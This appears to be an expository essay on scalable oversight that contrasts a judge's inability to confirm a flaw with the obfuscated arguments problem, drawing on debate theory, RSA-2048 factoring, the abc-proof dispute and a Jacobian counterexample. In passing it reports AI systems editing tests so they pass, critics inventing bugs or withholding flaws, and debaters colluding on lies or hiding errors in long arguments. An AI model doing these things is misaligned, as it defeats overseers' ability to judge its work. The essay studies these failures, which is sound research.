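# How the verifiable-flaw ceiling differs from the obfuscated arguments problem

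## Two ways an AI critic can fail to expose a wrong answer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. It matters because developers train these systems partly on human verdicts: people, or models that imitate them, rate the system's answers, and training pushes the system toward whatever earns high ratings. If the raters keep missing a certain kind of mistake, training rewards it. One family of proposals therefore brings in a second AI, the critic, which looks for flaws in an answer and reports them to the judge, the human whose verdict counts. (In many experiments a weaker AI model stands in for the human.)

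This arrangement can fail in two ways that look alike from the outside, because in both the judge accepts a wrong answer even though an AI had detected that it was wrong. In the first, the critic points to a real flaw, but the judge cannot tell whether it is real. In the second, the critic cannot point to the flaw because it is somewhere in a very long argument and no one can find it.

Some work needs no human judge. A program can check a numerical answer or a formal proof, and a test suite can check code. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of work that can't be checked this way, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions with several defensible options, and unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising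 one. An expert who reads the finished paper may not realize that the agent did this. Tests for code can also be unreliable, because AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests so that they always pass.

Hiring careful people doesn't solve the problem either. In a study reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid programmers to review code written by ChatGPT. The programmers had a median of five years' experience and spent about fifty minutes on each piece, but they caught fewer planted bugs than AI critics did.

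### Critique and debate

A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an answer. McAleese and colleagues give an example in which a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a directory named "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with the name of that directory. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code, objected that this check is insecure because a user could get around it with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) or a directory with a similar name.

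The name "/safedir_private" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open files in there too. A judge who can run the code can confirm this with one test, which is easier than spotting the flaw, since that took some knowledge of how path checks go wrong. The case for critique depends on this difference in effort. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) assume that judging the critic's work should be simpler than judging the original work, as verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

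In debate, an AI can reply to criticism of its answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Neither has to lie, because both may give the same answer if they think it is correct.

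The file-path review can be turned into a debate. The function's author might reply to the critic that the code cleans up every path before checking it, so similar names cannot cause trouble. The critic then names a single file, "/safedir_private/passwords.txt", and the dispute is now only about whether the function opens it. The judge can settle that by running the function once, without knowing who is right about path handling in general.

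Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. They also give a theoretical argument for it from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can only do quick (polynomial-time) computations can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by looking at one proposed answer. If the same judge watches two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomical number of steps.

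The extra reach comes from the judge never looking at most of the argument. A debater splits its claim into subclaims that together should establish it, which is called a decomposition. The opponent picks one subclaim to dispute, the debater splits that one again, and so on. This repeated splitting, called recursion, stops at a leaf, a subclaim simple enough for the judge to decide directly.

Irving and colleagues illustrate recursion with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points out a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range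 of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. With some addition and one primality test, the judge learns whether to believe a count that would have taken a billion tests to verify directly.

The method works if Bob picks the false half every time, which he can do if he can count the primes in each half. The theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can. But if Bob knew that the total was wrong and could not count the halves, he would have to guess. If Alice kept her error in one half at each split, his chance of following it through all thirty splits would be (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion.

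### From suspicion to confirmation

Four things have to happen before a wrong answer comes to light:

1. The critic suspects that the answer is wrong.
2. The critic locates the flaw: it identifies which step or part of the answer is wrong.
3. The critic states the flaw to the judge.
4. The judge confirms the flaw, that is, establishes that it is real.

Saunders and colleagues trained their models on a similar set of tasks. The models had to judge whether an answer contained any flaw, write a critique, and judge whether a given critique was valid. Writing a critique requires both finding a flaw and stating it, so a model that fails at this task may have failed at either step.

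All four steps went smoothly in the file-path review, but they might not have. Suppose ChatGPT's function had checked the path correctly but opened the file a fraction of a second later. In that gap, another program could replace the file with a link to something outside the directory. The critic can name the two lines of code between which this happens. But a judge who knows nothing about programs that run side by side may test the function a thousand times, see no problem, and reject a correct critique.

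The verifiable-flaw ceiling is the limit on critique-based oversight set by which flaws the judge can confirm once the critic has pointed them out. The failure occurs at the last step, when the judge evaluates the critique. In 2018, Irving and colleagues noted that flaws themselves may be too hard to judge, and proposed further rounds of debate to solve this. They left open whether people are good enough judges for this to work.

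Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define the confirming step more precisely. Their judge has a fixed limit on effort and returns one of three verdicts on an alleged flaw: upheld, rejected or unresolved. In these terms, the ceiling appears whenever the judge rejects a true accusation or leaves it unresolved.

How often that happens depends on the subject. Marro and colleagues single out domains in which, for every wrong answer, there is some evidence that the judge can check against a short excerpt, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an algebra mistake. Matters of taste lack this property, and so do claims that something exists when no one shows how to construct it. Their method, which ranks AI models against each other, drops the unresolved cases, but that isn't an option for someone who has to decide whether to install a piece of code.

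The obfuscated arguments problem arises two steps earlier, when the critic has to locate the flaw. In the 2020 report *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater who defends a false conclusion with an argument of many plausible steps, a few of which are false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false.

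Suppose the argument has 10,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 100 of them, chosen at random. The judge has a 1% chance of checking the false step. In the other 99% of cases, all 100 steps hold up, just as they would if the whole argument were sound. Confirming the error may still be easy, because the judge might see it within a minute if shown the right step.

The critic can't expose a wrong answer just by announcing that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. Honest arguments may also be long, and a single mistake may be enough to invalidate them. In both cases, one side says the risk of an error is low enough to trust the conclusion, the other says it is too high, and the steps the judge samples look fine, so the two cases look nearly identical to the judge.

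According to Barnes and Christiano, the obfuscated arguments problem arises only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that if there were a flaw, it would have been found by now. An expert may have excellent reasons to believe this, from long experience with similar questions, and still be unable to explain them in steps an outsider can follow.

The problem affects a central part of debate, its use of recursion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debate needs recursion because an argument that humans can judge may be far too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short. Someone has to choose a path through the long version, and an obfuscated argument leaves the honest debater with no way to tell which path to choose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses debate as its main example of AI-assisted oversight,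 therefore requires that an honest debater be able to counter bad-faith arguments efficiently.

### The chance of exposure

Leave suspicion aside for a moment, and assume that a critic which has located a flaw also reports it. The chance that the flaw comes to light is then

P(exposed) = P(located) × P(confirmed | located)

where the last term is the chance that the judge confirms the flaw, given that the critic has located it. Obfuscation drives the first factor toward zero. The verifiable-flaw ceiling is a low value of the second.

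If a critic locates 90% of flaws and a judge confirms 10% of those, 9% of the flaws are exposed. The result is the same if the critic locates 10% and the judge confirms 90%, so someone who counts only the unexposed flaws could not tell the two cases apart. If both critics were perfect and the judges' confirmation rates stayed the same, exposure would rise to 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. The judge's ability is therefore a ceiling, because exposure can never exceed the rate at which the judge confirms the flaws a critic locates, however good the critic is.

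The factors also affect each other. Suppose a critic locates the 50 most obvious of 100 flaws, and the judge confirms 40 of them. A stronger critic locates the same 50 and another 30, all subtle, and the judge confirms only 3 of the additional flaws. The critic's success rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the judge's falls from 80% to 54%, so exposure rises only from 40% to 43%. Some flaws also do not fit the formula well. McAleese and colleagues point out that a complex bug may be spread over many lines of a program and be hard to localize or explain. It is then unclear what would count as pointing to the bug.

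A larger simplification is that the formula counts only true accusations. A judge who believes every critic would score 100% on the second factor and be useless. McAleese and colleagues found that their critics sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead reviewers into new errors. A judge who upholds 80% of true accusations and 80% of false ones has learned nothing from the critic, so the rate at which a judge confirms real flaws means little without the rate at which the same judge accepts false ones.

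In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of AI models. They found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

### Names and near neighbours

The name "obfuscated arguments problem" comes from the 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, which described debates between people over physics questions. They credit others with raising the general worry some years earlier. They added the observation that human debaters could often build such arguments and that these were hard to tell from honest ones.

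The failure to confirm seems to have no settled name, and "verifiable-flaw ceiling" is just a descriptive label. Two existing terms come close. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses "judge hacking" to mean an AI exploiting a judge's biases and prior beliefs, but even an unbiased judge could be unable to follow a correct critique. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between discrimination and critique, which is how much better a model is at telling that an answer is poor than at giving a critique that a human accepts as valid. That gap is broader than the ceiling because it also includes cases where the critic found no particular flaw, or found one and did not mention it.

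OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the same research, describes models that know about problems they "can't or don't articulate". These are two different failures. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a poor summary by the writing style of a careless author without knowing what is wrong with it, so it can't articulate the flaw. A critic that has found the flaw but doesn't report it lacks the right incentive, and the usual remedy is to reward it for reporting flaws. Irving and colleagues kept their game strictly competitive partly because two AIs that could gain by cooperating might agree on a consistent set of lies.

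A critic that never notices anything wrong is a simpler case, and it needs to become more capable or look harder. We learn little from this critic or the silent one about obfuscation and the ceiling, since both of them involve a critic that knows the answer is wrong and is trying to say so.

It is still unclear whether the remaining failures share a cause. One possible cause is that experts, human or artificial, often know things for reasons they cannot explain to an outsider. It is also unclear whether a fix for one failure helps with the other. Recursion complicates this second question. Irving and colleagues introduced it so that a judge could settle disputes that were too hard to judge all at once, but every further split gives a dishonest debater another place to hide the error.

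## Factoring a large number: a flaw anyone could confirm and no one can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. It belongs to the RSA Factoring Challenge, a list of numbers that people have been trying to split into primes since 1991. The challenge tests the security of RSA, an encryption method that would fail if someone could factor such numbers quickly. In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example of an obfuscated argument, two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors.

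The honest debater knows that the number has factors other than 1 and itself, but doesn't know what they are. The debater can know this because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. One classical test uses Fermat's little theorem. If p is a prime other than 2, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 7, 2^6 = 64, which is one more than a multiple of 7. For 15, 2^14 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The test shows this without finding the factors 3 and 5. For a number as long as RSA-2048, the test takes about two thousand squarings, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

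The honest debater reports that RSA-2048 failed such a test, and then has to show that the test is reliable. The debater's proof has two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that any number that fails the test is composite (not prime).

The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

If both claims were true, the number would have no prime factors. The honest debater therefore knows that at least one claim is false, and has to say which.

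Taken literally, the example has a loophole. One of the two primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it. If X is below the square root, the larger prime makes claim 2 false, and if X is above it, the smaller prime makes claim 1 false, so the honest debater can name a false claim at the first split without factoring anything. The dishonest debater can close the loophole by discussing only numbers up to the square root, since every composite number has a prime factor in that range. It then claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root, and exactly one of these claims is false.

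The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as anyone can tell, the smaller prime is equally likely to be above or below it. A debater who could always pick the false claim could also factor the number. Each correct pick would halve the range that contains the prime, and the range starts with fewer than 2^1024 numbers, so 1,024 picks would leave only the prime. Bob had a similar task in the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, but he could count the primes in each half.

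If the honest debater did know the prime, the judge could confirm it with one division. A factor is a certificate, meaning evidence that lets a judge check a claim quickly. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a smaller number from the challenge, which Weis found with the AI model Claude. Anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the result.

This makes the example a pure case of obfuscation. The judge would almost certainly confirm the flaw once someone located it, but the critic has almost no chance of locating it. A judge better at confirming flaws would make no difference, because the critic would not find a factor for the judge to check. A critic that could factor RSA-2048 would raise the chance of exposing the flaw from almost 0 to almost 1.

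### Whether RSA-2048 is still unfactored

As of 1 December 2026, no one had published the factors, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question. Weis had set the record in September by factoring a number with 896 binary digits, which took about 30 GPU-years (the work of 30 graphics processors running for a year). Extrapolating from the best publicly known method, the site estimates that RSA-2048 would take 35 billion times as much work, or about a trillion GPU-years.

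Someone may have a better method and be keeping it secret. In late November, rumours spread that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing them, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), but no lab had confirmed them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms.

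Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, argues that the problem is probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, a different family of encryption methods from RSA. The US National Security Agency had listed those curves among the things to find and replace, but accepted RSA as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare was more cautious, saying that the company had been briefed and people should assume RSA is affected too.

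If a fast factoring method exists, a critic that knows the method would win this debate. The dishonest debater would then need a different problem, where it is easy to know that a solution exists but hard to find it.

### Splitting a false claim again and again

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either side knows, has a 50% chance of being true. It then claims both A and A ⇒ F (A implies F), which together establish F.

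In the factoring example, F is "RSA-2048 has no prime factors" and A is "RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X". An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. We know that F is false, so A ⇒ F is false if A is true and true if A is false. So exactly one of A and A ⇒ F is the flaw, and the two are equally likely to be false.

The dishonest debater now has to defend A and A ⇒ F. It could defend A by claiming B and B ⇒ A, where B is another uncertain statement. But B might be false even when A is true, which would add a second flaw and make the argument easier to expose. The recipe avoids this by using the pair B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If A is true, both hold, whether or not B is true. If A is false, exactly one fails, and B determines which. The debater splits A ⇒ F in the same way, with another uncertain statement C.

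After two rounds there are four leaves, and the false one depends on A, B and C:

| If A is | and | the only false leaf is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If the statements are independent coin flips, each row has a 25% chance of being the real situation.

The splitting can continue to any depth. A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false, so there is still exactly one false leaf. At depth k there are 2^k leaves, and each has a 2^−k chance of being the false one.

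At depth 20, there are 1,048,576 leaves. A judge who checks 1,000 of them at random finds the false one with probability 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1%. To have an even chance of finding it, the judge would need to check more than half a million leaves. Each further round of splitting doubles the number needed.

The dishonest debater does much less work. In a recursive debate it splits only the claim under dispute, so it reaches a leaf after twenty splits and never writes out the other million leaves. It also doesn't need to know where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the obfuscated arguments problem as one where the dishonest debater has a strategy that takes little computation, but the honest debater has to solve an intractable problem to win.

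When the debate reaches a leaf, the honest debater has to say, if it reports its real beliefs, that the leaf is about 99.9999% likely to be true. It would say the same about any other leaf, even though it is certain that the whole argument is wrong. These beliefs are consistent, just as you can expect each ticket in a lottery to lose and still know that one will win. But a judge who hears about only one leaf will hear the honest debater more or less concede it.

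### The same doubt about a sound proof

The judge can't rely on the honest debater's claim that there is a flaw somewhere, because the judge doesn't know which debater is honest, and the dishonest one can make the same complaint about the proof that the primality test works. The dishonest debater can say that either the lemma is false or it doesn't imply that the test is reliable, without knowing which. If the debaters keep expanding that proof, they reach a small step that the honest debater calls correct and the dishonest debater calls very probably correct.

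If a judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent claims to suspect a hidden error, a dishonest debater can get any long proof rejected, even a sound one. Requiring someone to point to the error would prevent this, but the judge would then accept obfuscated arguments.

Spot checks barely help. Suppose an argument has 1,048,576 steps, and the judge thinks it is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. The judge checks 1,000 random steps and finds no error. A sound argument would always pass this check, but a flawed one would also pass 99.9% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the judge should now be 50.02% confident that the argument is sound. To become 90% confident, the judge would have to check about 932,000 steps without finding an error.

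A judge with that much time wouldn't need a debate. As Barnes and Christiano point out, both sides could then write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every step.

The number of flaws matters as well as the length of the argument. If an argument with a million steps could reach a false conclusion only when at least 1% of its steps were false, 1,000 random checks would miss every false step about four times in 100,000. Barnes and Christiano therefore think that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably turn up a flaw. The argument has to be either fairly small or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn its conclusion.

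This weakens the theoretical case for debate. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048 by trying every candidate. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can only trust conclusions in a class called MA, though debate was supposed to go further. MA is roughly the class of problems where one side can write out a whole proof and the judge can check it quickly using some random choices.

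### What a harder example would need

Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA-2048 example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look too different. The honest debater could explain that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring. If that proof contained a mistake, a capable opponent should be able to find it, so the opponent's failure is evidence that the proof is sound. But we would expect the honest debater to fail to find a prime factor whether or not one exists, so its failure is not evidence that there are none. Once the judge understands this, it can reject arguments that depend on a search no one could finish.

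A commenter on the report asked why the judge couldn't just verify every step of the honest argument. This objection seems right for the Fermat test, because the theorem has a short proof. A patient judge could go through the whole proof and then run the test, without learning which of the dishonest debater's claims was false. A better judge would help in this sense, because they wouldn't need to find the flaw.

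In a harder example, the honest argument would be too long to check and would depend on so many steps that one mistake could ruin it. The dishonest argument would consist of claims that an honest debater might plausibly make, unlike a bare assertion that a huge range of numbers contains no factor. The honest debater would also be unable to convince the judge that any mistake in its own argument would have been found by now. Barnes and Christiano say the physics questions in their debates allowed arguments of this kind.

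They also mention that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. A well-known case is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's recolouring method fails. Other mathematicians could confirm the failure by following Kempe's procedure on that map.

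## The dispute over the abc proof: a flaw located but not confirmed by outsiders

Heawood's map let others check his objection to Kempe for themselves. Mathematicians outside the subject still have no practical way to do the same in the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted the proof in 2012. In 2018 two critics named the step they thought failed, and Mochizuki rejected their objection.

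The conjecture is about equations a + b = c between positive whole numbers with no common prime factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is called the radical, and it is usually much bigger than c. For 8 + 15 = 23, the radical is 2 × 3 × 5 × 23 = 690. High powers can make it smaller than c, as in 5 + 27 = 32, where the radical is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture sets a limit on such exceptions. For every ε > 0, there should be a constant K, depending only on ε, such that c < K × radical^(1+ε) for all these equations.

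Mochizuki derived this from his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), in four long papers. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians who want to check the theory by computer, says the papers are extremely hard to verify in the ordinary way because they introduce so much terminology and depend on so much of his earlier work.

For the first six years, doubters could not say what was wrong with the proof. Slashdot's *Titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture* quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that mathematicians were "very loath" to claim there was a problem because they couldn't point to a definitive error. The mathematician Brian Conrad said that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle would vouch for the proof, even off the record.

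### The step that Scholze and Stix named

In March 2018 the German number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They came away convinced there was no proof. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix locate the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper and say that small changes will not fix it.

The corollary is an inequality about elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation that one can attach to the numbers a, b and c. Let D measure the size of the curve and let d, roughly speaking, measure the primes involved. The proof needs to show that D cannot be much larger than 6d. It uses an auxiliary prime ℓ, and in Scholze and Stix's approximate version the inequality is

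−D/(2ℓ) ≤ the average of j·d − j²·D/(2ℓ), for j from 1 to (ℓ−1)/2.

If ℓ = 101, then j runs from 1 to 50, the average of j is 25.5, and the average of j² is 858.5. The inequality becomes −D/202 ≤ 25.5d − 858.5D/202, which rearranges to D ≤ 6.007d, the bound needed for the proof.

Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports the inequality only without the factor j². The inequality then becomes −D/202 ≤ 25.5d − D/202. The D terms cancel, leaving 0 ≤ 25.5d, which is true but gives no information about the size of the curve.

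Their reason is that the argument measures its quantities on several copies of the real number line, so comparing quantities on different copies requires a conversion between their scales. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of the copies and conversions, and found that following the conversions all the way round multiplies a number by j². It is as if someone changed dollars into euros, then yen, then back into dollars at official rates, and ended up with hundreds of times as much money. At least one of the conversions must be wrong, and correcting it removes the j² from the inequality.

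To get this diagram, they greatly simplified the theory and treated as identical many objects that Mochizuki keeps apart. They acknowledge this, but say that Mochizuki could not convince them during the week that the simplifications were illegitimate, and that they are certain the problem would remain if they restored every subtlety.

### Mochizuki's answer

Mochizuki holds that the simplifications caused the problem. Scholze and Stix report that on the last day in Kyoto he told them the diagram does match up if one allows some "blurring" of the quantities. They replied that the blurring would have to be as large as the mismatch, which would make the inequality useless. In his written response, which Project LANA quotes, Mochizuki agreed that the mismatch appears whenever one works within a single system of addition and multiplication. But his theory uses more than one, and he denies that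 the proof depends on their diagram.

So both sides accept the calculation, and disagree about whether it describes the proof.

The journal of Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. *Latest on abc*, a blog post from the time of the acceptance, pointed out that Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor. Scholze said that his judgment had not changed. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in the theory. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete because it never establishes that certain structures exist in more than one version, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that multiple versions cannot exist.

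An outsider can follow the arithmetic with ℓ = 101 in a few minutes. Deciding whether Mochizuki's argument loses the j² requires knowing the theory, and people who know it disagree, so outsiders are left to go by reputation. Scholze won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, a few months after the Kyoto meeting. Mochizuki had proved major theorems in the field on which IUT builds, and Scholze and Stix themselves call one of them striking.

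### The attempt to check the proof by computer

Project LANA is an effort to translate the disputed argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The group has somewhat more than ten members, including Hoshi and several experienced Lean users, and it began preparing in 2023. After a series of intensive meetings, it narrowed the dispute to whether two ways of measuring a certain object can agree. One is direct, and the other uses Mochizuki's reconstruction method, which leaves some choices open. The corollary would follow if the two measurements agreed for at least one of those choices.

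In July 2026 the group reported that it had no proof of this claim, which it called "not manifestly false". It could not say whether the papers have a gap or its members had failed to understand them. Many members think the original paper contains no proof that one could formalize, but the group did not reach a consensus. It also concluded that Scholze and Stix's diagram does not by itself establish a defect, because the group reads the proof as comparing quantities at a different point.

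Mochizuki has a Lean project too. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he writes that his group's code already records the logic of the last part of the proof in a form nobody can deny, but is still too skeletal to release. Project LANA has discussed such code with his side and found many black boxes, or parts assumed without proof. LANA thinks the code does not yet prove the disputed claim.

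Readers have drawn opposite conclusions even from the July report. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, concluded in *Various and Sundry* (2026) that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one. A commenter responded by citing passages in which LANA rejects part of Scholze and Stix's argument. Woit replied that he didn't find it remotely plausible that Mochizuki had a proof which Scholze, Stix and LANA had all failed to understand. He called this a non-expert opinion and added that the experts he used to consult no longer want to discuss the matter.

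### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose a judge upholds true accusations at rate t and false ones at rate f. By Bayes' rule, when the judge upholds an accusation, the odds that it is true are

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × t/f.

Suppose we start with even odds that the flaw is real. If the judge accepts 90% of true accusations (t = 0.9) and 10% of false ones (f = 0.1), an acceptance raises the odds to 9 to 1, and we can be 90% confident that the flaw is real. If both rates are 0.6, an acceptance leaves us at 50%. So does a rejection, since the judge rejects 40% of true accusations and 40% of false ones.

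Most readers of Scholze and Stix's report are probably close to the second case. They may well find it persuasive, but a mistaken report by two mathematicians of that calibre would persuade them too.

A better critic can change the starting odds, but it doesn't change the ratio as long as the judge's rates stay the same. If 95% of a critic's accusations are true, the judge can be 95% confident in the next one before reading it. When t equals f, reading it doesn't change that confidence, so all of it comes from the critic's record.

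Mathematicians earn such records on problems that other people can check. An AI critic trained on this judge's verdicts has a harder time earning one, because the judge upholds true and false accusations at the same 60% rate, so training doesn't favor true accusations.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. At each point, such a map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume nearby. If the determinant isn't zero, one can undo the map near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the whole map with polynomials.

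Alpöge's map takes three numbers x, y and z. It can be written as

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The check has two parts. Differentiate each of the three formulas with respect to x, y and z, and combine the nine results into the determinant. Everything cancels except the number −2, so the map meets the condition of the conjecture. Then put in these points:

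| x | y | z | (u, v, w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

In the second row, for example, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Three different points map to the same result, so the result alone doesn't determine which point it came from. The map therefore has no inverse, and the conjecture is false.

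A patient student can do all of this by hand, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for doing it by computer. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. It is like a factor of a huge number in both respects. If a judge gets this check wrong one time in a thousand, t is 0.999 and f is 0.001, and a single verdict raises a 50% probability to 99.9%. The check does not depend on whether the judge trusts Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

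Scholze and Stix offered no example of this kind. They claimed only that Mochizuki had not proved the abc conjecture, not that it is false. A concrete example can expose a faulty proof of a true theorem, as Heawood's map did, but it has to be a case in which some step of the proof fails. Scholze and Stix objected that a step does not follow from the ones before it, and a judge has to understand the argument to confirm that.

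### What a machine-checked proof changes

For proofs, the nearest equivalent is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The four-colour theorem, which Kempe failed to prove, now has a formal proof. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, which both locates the error and confirms it. The person running the checker doesn't need to know the subject.

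This works even for proofs that no one could read. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all the files, confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and running the proof through Lean's core checker and a second, independently written checker. He found no errors. He could confirm the proof well before he could explain it, since his own draft of a version for human readers still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

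Someone still has to check that the theorem is stated correctly, because the computer only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. In the abc conjecture, the constant K may depend on ε but on nothing else. If a translation into Lean mistakenly let K depend on a, b and c as well, the statement would be trivial, since one could pick a large enough K for each equation separately. Lean would accept a proof of it, and the file could still be labelled a proof of the abc conjecture. Rubinstein therefore presents the five theorems as written in Lean and explains why they match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization.

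The code needs checking too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written code of this kind is good evidence only after certain tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's release. Lean's core checker has also had a bug, which is a good reason to use a second checker.

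On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture as well. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had so far released only the Lean statements, with the placeholder "sorry" where each proof should be. His proof could settle the conjecture without settling the dispute, because Mochizuki's argument might be invalid even if its conclusion is true. To vindicate Mochizuki, someone would have to prove Corollary 3.12 in Lean by his method, without assuming the claim LANA is stuck on. If the attempt failed, his supporters could still say that whoever made it had misunderstood the theory.

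## The 2020 physics debates that revealed obfuscated arguments

Outsiders cannot look up who is right in the abc dispute, but a team at OpenAI staged smaller disputes in which the researchers knew the answer and the judge did not. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers in front of a judge who knew little physics. The honest debater defended the right answer and had to be truthful, while the dishonest debater defended a wrong one and could use any trick. The debaters stood in for AI systems with expert knowledge, and the judge for the people who supervise them.

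*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work from the second half of 2019. It compares the problem to paying a physicist for answers that look good to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. The researchers wanted rules that would let judges pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

### The puzzles and the judges

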